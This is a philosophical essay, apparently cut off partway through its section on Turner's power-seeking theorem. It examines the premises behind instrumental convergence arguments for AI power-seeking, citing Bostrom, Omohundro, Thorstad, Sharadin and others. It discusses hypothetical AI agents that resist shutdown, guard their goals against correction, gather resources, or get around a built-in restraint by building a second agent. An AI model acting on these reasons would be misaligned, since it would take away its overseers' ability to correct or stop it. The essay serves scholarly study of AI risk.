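# Which metaphysical premises instrumental convergence arguments depend on

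## The argument and how to test what it depends on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims have reason to do many of the same things to achieve them. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions for what they will bring about. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with a final goal. Staying in existence, gathering resources and gaining power over events seem helpful for almost any final goal. Proponents conclude that capable artificial agents will tend to do these things even if nobody built them to. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and both critics and defenders now quote the wording that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has become one of the main reasons people give for fearing that advanced artificial intelligence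 could escape human control.

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi. Computers, electricity and people are not part of that goal, but the machine can compute more digits with a thousand processors than with ten, and it stops computing if somebody switches it off. More processors and an uninterrupted power supply therefore serve the goal, and so, perhaps, does keeping people away from the switch. The same things would help if the goal were to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach.

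None of this requires the machine to be greedy or afraid of death. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, compares the case to air travel. Passengers buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they value buying tickets for its own sake.

### Four claims in one argument

The story about pi combines four claims that need different evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three of them and takes the fourth from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

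| Claim | What it amounts to | Name in Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | People can build capable artificial systems that select actions for their effects on some goal. | Possibility and Incentives (Carlsmith's premises) |
| Usefulness claim | Survival, resources and power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. | Goal Realization |
| Pursuit claim | A wide range of capable agents will in fact pursue those things. | Goal Pursuit |
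| Catastrophe claim | They will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity if they succeed. | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

Carlsmith's argument requires more than the existence claim does, namely that powerful agentic systems become feasible and affordable by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build them. Only the possibility of such systems matters for the metaphysical question, and similar systems already exist. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. Whether such a system has a goal, or only behaves as if it had one, is a further question.

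Tarsney also gives a clean reason to believe the usefulness claim, at least for survival. Picture the agent's future as a branching tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow yields a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. Let *D* be the set of lotteries open to the agent if somebody destroys it now, and *S* the set open to it if it survives. *D* has a single member, namely whatever will happen without the agent. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by sitting still, so *D* lies inside *S*. Now let *u* be any function that scores outcomes by how well they serve a final goal. Whatever *u* is,

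$$\max_{l \in S} \mathbb{E}_l[u] \;\ge\; \max_{l \in D} \mathbb{E}_l[u],$$

because adding options to a set cannot lower the value of the best one. Tarsney then considers an agent with a random *u*, drawn in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no scoring in advance and gives zero probability to complete indifference. If *S* is strictly larger than *D*, such an agent is more likely to choose survival than destruction. If survival widens its options in every direction, it chooses survival with probability one.

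The inequality is about goals. To draw conclusions about what an agent does, Tarsney has to assume that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes the option with the highest average score. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also grants that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one set of options rarely contains another. Arbital illustrates the same worry with plane tickets. If you badly need to be in San Francisco, a $20,000 ticket there is better than staying at home, but it is not better than a $400 ticket. Similarly, showing that power is better than nothing for most goals does not show that it is better than the other alternatives.

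Thorstad mainly objects to the step from usefulness to pursuit. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. What an agent will do depends on everything it cares about, so it can't be inferred just from what would help with one of its goals.

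A defender of convergence can reply that if we combine everything Thorstad cares about into one large final goal, robbing the bank no longer serves that goal, so what is useful and what Thorstad would pursue match again. This seems right, and for the pi machine, which has only one goal, the two never differed. But the defender then has to show that power helps with most of the combinations of goals that real agents might have, some of which will include scruples, and not just with pi, paperclips and sand taken one at a time.

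Even if the pursuit claim is true, it falls well short of establishing the catastrophe claim. Thorstad hopes to draw his salary every month, which is a way of pursuing resources. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and fewer still seek total control over humanity. Most people who don't seek it would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The catastrophe claim therefore needs an argument about how far an agent would go in pursuing resources. Tarsney lists two further premises in the argument for catastrophe: developers cannot be very confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power, and an agent with superhuman abilities that values power would endanger humanity.

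### Where metaphysics could come in

Physicalism is the view that everything is either physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates the second possibility with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. Physicalists think the physical facts fix the facts about minds, animals and courts of law in the same way, so an exact physical copy of our world would be a copy of it in every respect.

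Some dualists could accept that last sentence, because they hold that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones even though the two differ in nature. Many philosophers therefore find the dot-matrix definition too weak. The difference hardly matters for questions about what a machine could do, since both sides expect the same arrangement of matter to produce the same machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) covers the main rivals:

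- Dualists hold that mind and body are both real and fundamentally distinct. Substance dualists think that minds are non-physical things, property dualists that physical things such as human beings have mental properties over and above their physical ones.
- Idealists hold that matter is at bottom mental.
- Panpsychists hold that the things physics describes are, deep down, partly or wholly mental.
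- Aristotle's hylomorphism treats a material thing as matter together with the form that organises it, and identifies the soul of a living creature with its form.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 22 per cent dualism and 8 per cent panpsychism. If the argument from instrumental convergence needed physicalism, the roughly three in ten who favoured dualism or panpsychism could reject it for that reason alone.

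Views about what the world is made of bear most directly on the existence claim. If choosing means to an end required a non-physical soul, and engineers could not supply one, nobody could build the pi machine as described. A property dualist need not accept this conclusion, since on that view the right physical arrangement may bring mental properties with it. Physicalism does not guarantee that the machine is possible either. Many physicalists believe that physically very different creatures can share psychological properties (multiple realizability), but this is an extra thesis, and a physicalist could reject it and hold that only brains can choose means to an end.

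People who agree about what the world contains can still disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, revisits a division that the philosopher Ernest Nagel drew in 1977. On the intentional view, a system has a goal if it mentally represents some end and acts to bring that end about. On the program view, it has a goal if an internal program guides the process towards its endpoint. Nagel preferred the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed if its parts are organised so that it can reach its end by different routes and stay on course when something disturbs it. The pi machine might have a goal on the system-property view but not on the intentional view. Okasha also raises a doubt that applies to all three views, about whether talk of goals in nature states facts or only projects a human way of thinking onto things. Goal realism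 is the view that a system's goals are facts about it and not just a useful way of describing it.

The agent's own beliefs about the world also matter, and they may be false. According to Arbital, an agent will not automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. A pi machine that believed its thinking happened outside the physical world might see no reason to protect its processors, even if physicalism is true. Bostrom mentions a related case in which an agent suspects it is in a computer simulation, and its instrumental reasons depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in. Correct beliefs may not be necessary, though. Arbital also describes a system that does better after its programmers give it more computing power, and learns by reinforcement to repeat whatever preceded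 the gain.

### Denying one premise at a time

To test whether the argument depends on a premise, we deny that premise, keep everything else the same, and check whether each of the four claims still holds as stated, holds only after rewording, or fails. A premise is load-bearing if denying it makes at least one of the claims fail or lose its support.

If the pi machine places no value on its own existence for its own sake, all four claims still hold, because the argument relies only on survival's instrumental value. If the machine is a program that can copy itself onto other computers, losing any one computer does little to hinder its goal, as Bostrom noticed. The usefulness claim would then need to say that it helps if some copy with the same goal keeps running. If the machine calculates digits by a fixed routine and never compares one course of action with another, extra processors would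 still be useful because they would yield more digits, but the machine would not try to get them. If engineers could build only machines of that sort, the existence claim would be false and the pursuit claim would not apply to any artificial agents.

Keeping everything else fixed is hard because people tend to hold philosophical positions in combination. Someone who thinks that no purely physical thing has a mind, and also that having a goal requires a mind, will deny that a purely physical machine has goals. The first belief is about what the world contains and the second is about goals. It takes some care to tell which of them undermines the argument, though very often it is the second.

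Showing that a claim is false is also different from removing a reason to believe it. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments "do not establish" the catastrophe claim, which leaves open that it is true. As Tarsney reads them, Thorstad's earlier work and a paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow likewise find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking, without claiming a comprehensive case against it. Tarsney then offers some support himself, with the result about lotteries. The distinction matters for physicalism. One might believe the existence claim because human brains are wholly physical and already choose means to ends, so other physical systems should be able to do so too. Refuting physicalism would remove that reason. But one might also believe the claim after watching a machine draw up a plan and revise it when something goes wrong, and the refutation would not affect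 this reason.

### Functions, goals and purpose without a designer

A function is what a part or trait is for, and a goal is what a whole system or its behaviour is directed at. In Okasha's example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology*, applies the distinction to a thermostat, where the whole device is arguably goal-directed and the metal strip inside it has the function of gauging temperature.

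Even a single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the movement more likely benefits the plankton by helping them avoid predators, but accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely goes along with its goal. The goal and function of a machine can differ too. If a company built the pi machine to test how its processors hold up under load, the machine's function would be to test hardware, but its goal would still be to produce digits of pi, and that goal is what gives it a use for more processors.

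Biology is relevant because it has the longest-running dispute about purposes that nobody assigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the dispute to Plato, who described a divine craftsman making living things from external models, and Aristotle, who placed the goal of a creature's development within the creature. William Paley argued in 1802 that the fit between organisms and their lives showed the work of a benevolent Creator. Darwin explained the same fit by natural selection, but biologists continued to say that hearts are for pumping blood, and philosophers have been trying to explain what makes this true ever since. On the selected-effects account, pumping is the heart's function because past selection favoured hearts for doing it. On the organisational account, it is the heart's function because it helps maintain the body, which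 in turn maintains the heart. An older tradition, from the engineering science of cybernetics, explained purposive behaviour in both animals and machines by feedback.

Each of these accounts sets a condition for real purpose that doesn't mention a designer's intentions, and a machine may or may not meet it. The comparison with machines has long been part of the dispute. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes how the debate has centred on an analogy between organisms and artefacts. Both are highly organised, but an artefact's purpose comes from outside it (extrinsic purpose), while an organism's seems to arise from its own nature (intrinsic purpose). A philosopher who takes that contrast seriously may deny that the pi machine has any purpose of its own, and the test requires such a denial.

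How much the denial weakens the argument depends on how goals relate to functions, which is disputed. Tugby argues that functions ultimately depend on goals. If the dependence ran the other way, so that only things with the right kind of function could have goals, a machine without the right history or organisation would have no goals, even though it might behave exactly like a machine that had them. Similarly, if a perfect duplicate of a human heart formed by chance, it would have no function on the selected-effects account, because it has no history of selection, but it would pump blood just as well.

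## What Bostrom's 2012 statement assumes

Omohundro and Bostrom gave the argument its two standard forms, which rest on different assumptions. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. On his account, a goal-seeking system will study its own workings and improve itself. As it does so, it will clarify its goals, turn them into a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), and then guard that function against change. It will also protect itself from harm and acquire resources. The paper came out in a conference volume in February 2008, and people usually cite it as 2008.

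Omohundro thought these tendencies would be hard to suppress. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he described a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its own source code. He expected it to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to make the changes. Whether it would do so depends on its goals. It has a reason to get around the nausea if the nausea merely obstructs those goals, but building a second agent may not help if one of them is to leave its code alone.

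Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes holds back. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because it saves them trouble with the other things they want. His thesis is about reasons. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This inference assumes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them.

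### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. The definition does not mention consciousness or require good sense about what to want. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

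According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must think there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, so that even a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build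 one. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. Opponents who think that intelligence brings moral insight would expect the society to fail, because any agent it built would either lack high intelligence or abandon the goal.

Armstrong assumes that human-level AI is possible, which is part of the existence claim. He also treats human beings as algorithms with an element of chance, on the grounds that every known law of nature is algorithmic. This view of humans comes close to physicalism, but he says it isn't vital to the paper and uses it mainly to compare people's goals with those of machines.

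The main objection to orthogonality is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that some things are worth doing and others are not, and that these beliefs would change what it wanted. David Hume would have disagreed. He thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act, and that some desire is always necessary as well. If Hume was right, the pi machine could learn everything there is to know about ethics and still want only digits. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not want to depend on it, so he describes three ways in which orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong:

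- Beliefs might motivate an agent to some extent, but the agent might also have standing desires strong enough to override them.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but which they could still set to pursue any given goal.

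The last possibility weakens the assumptions about minds, but it needs an account of what it means for such a system to have a goal. Armstrong informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. This definition is close to Nagel's system-property view and doesn't require the agent to have mental representations. Someone who holds the intentional view of goals would have to reject either Armstrong's definition or the idea that a system without beliefs and desires can have final goals.

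### Moral facts that motivate

If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must have some motive to comply, then an intelligent enough machine might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong and lose interest in doing so. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could still hold, because an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning and still lack some other faculty needed to grasp the moral facts.

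The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* has an example that helps Bostrom. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and he knows that the only way is to press a certain button. If he intends to press it, his intentions fit together well. On a value-based theory of reasons, it presumably isn't true that he ought to press the button, but this does not make him a bad planner.

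The example leaves open whether a much more intelligent planner could still miss what the madman misses. A machine that wanted to outmanoeuvre people would have to predict what they would find cruel or unfair, so it would know a great deal about moral opinion. Bostrom needs a gap between this knowledge and a full grasp of moral facts. If moral understanding takes a separate capacity, such as sympathy or first-hand experience of pain, the gap could be very wide. But if the general reasoning that leads to mathematical discoveries also leads to moral ones, the gap should shrink as intelligence grows, and might close. Armstrong cites a 1978 argument of this kind by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which holds that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

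Armstrong does not try to settle the debate about moral realism. He says that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a present-day trigger doesn't reason about anything and so is weak evidence about a machine that does.

Bostrom's argument can work even if intelligence and moral insight are partly linked. It requires only that a machine can become dangerous before it understands morality, or that its other desires can outweigh what it understands. A realist who hopes for safety has to rule out both possibilities. Even a moral machine would have uses for electricity, laboratories and its own continued operation, since it could do more good with them. Moral facts that motivate agents would therefore leave the usefulness claim intact,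 and would threaten the catastrophe claim only if nearly every sufficiently capable agent learned them in time and cared enough about them to restrain itself.

### How wide a spread of goals the argument needs

The convergence thesis needs only that survival and resources would help with a wide range of the goals that capable machines might have, so it does not depend on full orthogonality. Even if every possible AI system had the same final goal, such as preventing disease, all of them would want laboratories. Orthogonality matters because it counters the reassuring idea that anything clever enough to take over the world would be too wise to want to. Armstrong's weakest version of the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals, counters this idea almost as well as Bostrom's.

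A claim about which goals are possible does not establish how common they will be. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and Armstrong expects the first AI systems to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow target. We need a further premise about likelihood to move from "machines could want almost anything" to "most machines will want something that power helps with". Alexander Turner and colleagues try to supply that premise in later formal work.

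As the bank robbery example showed, the range must also consist of whole sets of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies this to shutdown and adds that a catastrophe would badly hinder many final goals. An agent that cared even moderately about human welfare might therefore resist a pointless shutdown but accept one that prevented a disaster. Thorstad thinks ruling this out requires assuming that agents place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. Bostrom's wording includes neither assumption.

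### The five instrumental goals

Bostrom names five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue. He argues for each separately, and for most he describes cases in which the reason does not hold.

| Instrumental goal | What the step needs | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The final goal concerns the future, and the agent can do something for it by still being there. | A copy or successor would do the job as well. |
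| Goal preservation | What the agent does later depends on its goals at that time, and it judges this by its goals now. | Others reward a change of goal, or the goal costs too much to store. |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning or more information would improve its decisions by more than it costs. | The agent has good advice, or wants to be ignorant of something. |
| Better technology | More efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs serve the goal. | Development costs too much, or the technology threatens the agent's own position. |
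| Resources | The goal takes physical means, and the agent can get and use more of them cheaply enough. | Rivals have already taken what there is, or transport is too expensive. |

Cognitive enhancement has the neatest mathematical support. Suppose an agent has to choose an action *a*, and could first learn the value of some unknown *x*. If *u* measures how well an outcome serves its goal, the value of the information is

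$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, x]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The difference can't be negative because the agent could always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway. But Bostrom notes that the model assumes that the agent does not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and that other agents can't see into its mind. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

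Here Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro, who expected self-improving systems to strive for rational economic behaviour. The usual argument for this is that a clever bookmaker could offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or never bets, has little reason to spend effort making its probabilities consistent.

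Technology can also help one agent and harm another. The Luddite weavers had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which would make cloth cheaper but their skills worthless. Bostrom therefore thinks better technology is a convergent goal only if we judge its benefits and drawbacks by the goals of a particular agent in a particular society. The case for seeking better technology is clearest for a "singleton", an agent so powerful that it has no serious rivals, though even a singleton might avoid inventions that could destabilise it.

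### Resources and the physical world

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals could have reason to keep acquiring resources even after it had enough computers to run its own mind. It would have nobody to impress, so the concern for status behind much human accumulation would not apply, but he argues that, given mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. An agent could use them to think faster, make backups or build defences. He imagines self-replicating spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes, that could settle a large part of the observable universe once the first one had been built and launched. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect that planet or to calculate how best to arrange it.

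He also considers an agent that cares less about the future the further away it is. Because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can grow only polynomially with time, while their present value shrinks exponentially, and one might think that expansion would eventually stop being worthwhile. Suppose, as a simplification of his reply, that a probe launched at time *t* costs *c* and brings in *b*, and that the agent discounts at rate *r*. The probe's present value is then

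$$e^{-rt}(b - c),$$

which is positive whenever *b* is greater than *c*, however large *t* is. Discounting shrinks the cost along with the benefit. On this picture the expansion ends only when the accelerating growth of the universe has carried all remaining matter out of reach.

These are all claims about physics and engineering, and most of them are compatible with any view about what minds are. A dualist who thinks that a soul directs the probes can agree that the probes need fuel, so denying physicalism does not refute the resource step. The step requires only that the success of most final goals depends on how physical things are arranged, and that the agent can rearrange them. This would be false in a world where minds got what they wanted by wishing for it, or of an agent whose only goal concerned something that matter cannot influence. Physicalism does not establish the step either,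 because the argument for unlimited acquisition would also fail in a wholly physical world where technology stalled or nobody could move energy over long distances.

### What it takes to increase the chances of a goal

Bostrom says that some things would increase the chances of achieving a goal, but he does not say what to compare those chances with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the whole case depends on this comparison. He grants that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The dangerous conclusion then follows if acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin therefore asks what "promotes" means.

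The most natural account is that an action promotes a goal *G* if it makes *G* more probable than some baseline. Each of the obvious baselines has problems. Suppose the baseline is the probability of *G* if the agent does nothing, and a job applicant, Artie, is certain to get the job if he does nothing further. Doing nothing would get him the job, but it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, because the probability that he gets the job by doing nothing is itself the baseline.

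Suppose instead that the baseline is how likely *G* was just before the agent acted. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88 per cent chance that he will publish regularly, a 10 per cent chance that he will publish sporadically and a 2 per cent chance that he will publish nothing. His chances of tenure in these three cases are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001, so his overall chance beforehand is

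$$0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.001 \approx 0.911.$$

If he then publishes sporadically, his chance falls to 0.75. On this account he has set back his own goal, although he has done far better than if he had published nothing.

Sharadin's remedy is to compare one action with another. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes *G* if

$$P(G \mid \varphi) > P(G \mid \psi).$$

Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's premise is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Sharadin shows why this matters with the example of Brett, who is more likely to get whatever he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only two options.

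Similarly, extreme resources are better than no resources for almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. The more worrying comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and Sharadin doesn't think extreme resources are generally better than moderate ones. He is no more likely to be able to buy a stick of gum with a million dollars than with one, and somebody who wants to be middle class would do worse with a fortune.

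Bostrom has a partial answer for easy goals. An agent that maximises expected utility and wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it has no better use for the resources. Someone buying gum who was equally anxious to be sure of success might also find some use for a second dollar, and even for a millionth. This answer requires an agent that cares about arbitrarily small gains in probability and can pursue them without giving up anything else it values. Most people would stop checking much sooner, and Bostrom doesn't explain in his general statement why a machine wouldn't.

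For open-ended goals such as computing pi, more resources do help. Sharadin replies first that Bostrom has not shown that most goals are open-ended, and second that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so the modest plan may have the better chance of success even for a system computing pi. This seems right about a newly built system surrounded by people who could switch it off. It has much less force against Bostrom's singleton, which has no rivals and can expand by launching a single probe. Whether pursuing extreme resources is the better plan therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as its goal, especially on how easy and safe it has become to acquire more.

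Sharadin also considers a fit-based account, which does not use probabilities. On this account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If someone's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain she counts brings the world closer to matching that goal. A bigger bank balance does not, so gathering resources promotes her goal only if the goal itself includes resources.

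The fit-based view would block Bostrom's argument, but it would also rule out many clear cases of taking the means to an end, such as buying a plane ticket. A ticket in a drawer doesn't in itself make the world more like one in which the traveller has arrived. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the fit-based view usually combine it with a probabilistic one, but then they again face the question of what to compare.

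His objection weakens the step about resources more than the step about self-preservation. Resources come in amounts, so there is nearly always a moderate alternative. The natural alternative to survival is destruction, and Tarsney's inequality compares these two. Even so, an agent that can survive only by fighting its operators must compare fighting with all its other options, including handing the work over to a successor.

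### The timing problem

Bostrom regards goal preservation as in one sense more fundamental than survival. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains the reasoning with a paperclip maximiser that considers adopting ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. It judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its present goal would clearly produce more, so it does not switch, however good the case for ecosystems may be.

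Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of instrumental convergence are concerned only with means-rationality, so they can't say that the paperclip maximiser ought to keep its goal because paperclips are worth having.

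Readers in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* debated the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she missed no chance to eat it that day. By Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so in declining she does not neglect the means to any goal of hers. According to the argument, she is never means-irrational, because she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

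This fits a well-known view of what instrumental rationality demands. On the approach in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, you must either intend the necessary means to your end or not intend the end, so you can comply by giving up the end.

The obvious reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. One critic in the LessWrong discussion makes this point with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She still wants the wall to be blue when she decides not to press it, so according to the critic she is irrational on the first day, because she neglects a necessary means to a goal she has.

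Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will need later, as Marian would if she threw away her only paintbrush on the first day. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal.

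Whether the exception is justified depends on what it is to have a goal. Some desires are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who plans to have coffee tomorrow loses nothing if they no longer want it by then. Parents' desire for their child to be safe next year is not conditional in this way, so they would not accept a pill that made them stop caring as an alternative to looking after the child. Marian may let her goal lapse if it is like the wish for coffee, but not if it is like the parents' concern.

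Another commenter expresses the difference in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time *t*, and $V_t$ the way the agent scores states at that time. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goals, which it has at time $t_0$, maximises the first of these sums, and one that judges each moment by the goals it will have then maximises the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big].$$

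The first agent protects its goals because a future self with different goals would do worse by its present standards. The second would like to rewrite itself immediately so that its goals are very easy to achieve. Southan and his co-authors claim only that means-rationality permits an agent to drop a goal, not that agents will behave like the second.

Southan concedes that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and that there may be other grounds for expecting an AI system to preserve its goals, for instance if engineers build it to judge the future as people often do. So the timing problem doesn't refute the usefulness claim. But instrumental rationality alone no longer supports the pursuit claim, which needs the extra premise that the agent judges the future by the goals it has now. Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that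 rationality produces a bias towards preserving those desires. But standard decision theory evaluates an agent's future by its present desires, so a defender of the timing problem can say that it already assumes the extra premise.

Bostrom's own exceptions rely on the same premise, because in each the agent changes its goal to serve the goal it already has. An agent might adopt honouring agreements as a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Häggström adds the case of a paperclip maximiser controlled by a more powerful AI system, which can read its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. Judged by its present goal, the maximiser should comply if that would result in more paperclips.

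### Copies and teleological threads

Besides programs that copy themselves, Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities until it is hard to tell where one ends and another begins. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to identify such agents by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Continuity of goals would then be a key part of what survival means for them.

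Despite how this sounds, the argument for self-preservation does not need a theory of personal identity for most goals. Suppose the operators of the pi machine are about to shut it down and it can save one of two successors. One has all the machine's memories but wants to make paperclips. The other remembers nothing, wants to compute pi and is just as capable. If memory makes a person the same over time, the machine lives on in the first successor, whereas on Bostrom's suggestion it lives on in the second. The machine can save the second without deciding which view is right, because it only has to predict which successor would compute more digits.

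Identity does matter if the goal refers to the agent itself. A machine whose goal is to compute pi itself, or to feel pleasure itself, has to decide whether a copy counts. Two copies of such a machine might compete for the same processors, whereas copies of a machine whose goal is only that pi be computed could divide the work. Even then, the agent needs only a belief about which future systems would be itself, and a false belief would guide its behaviour as effectively as a true one.

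The timing problem depends more on how we count agents, because it requires an agent that outlives its goal. If the exception that Southan, Ward and Semler make covers a machine that abandons its goal, it might seem to cover one that switches itself off, because that machine doesn't have the goal afterwards either. Instrumental rationality would then no longer support self-preservation either. They could answer that a machine that switches itself off never gives up its goal, and so neglects the means to an end it still has. But for an agent that is nothing more than a thread of final values, giving up the goal and ceasing to exist are the same event, so they couldn't give this answer.

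## What Turner's power-seeking theorem assumes

Bostrom claimed that survival and resources would help with a wide range of final goals, but he gave no way to measure the range. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They counted goals in a simplified mathematical world and proved that, under certain conditions, staying on is the best policy for at least as many goals as shutting down. The paper is usually dated 2021, when the conference version came out. The theorem was meant to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent machines to seek power and others who thought this fear projected human instincts onto them.

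### The model

The simplified world is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. At each step, the world is in one of finitely many states and the agent picks an action. The current state and the action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a larger discounted total.

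The reward function represents the final goal. The pi machine's reward would be higher in states where it has computed more digits. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and probabilities fixed, vary the reward function, and look for patterns in the optimal policies.

For this they need a description of the agent's options that leaves out what it wants. If the agent follows a policy π from a state *s*, its visit distribution records how often it will be in each state, with later visits counting for less:

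$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

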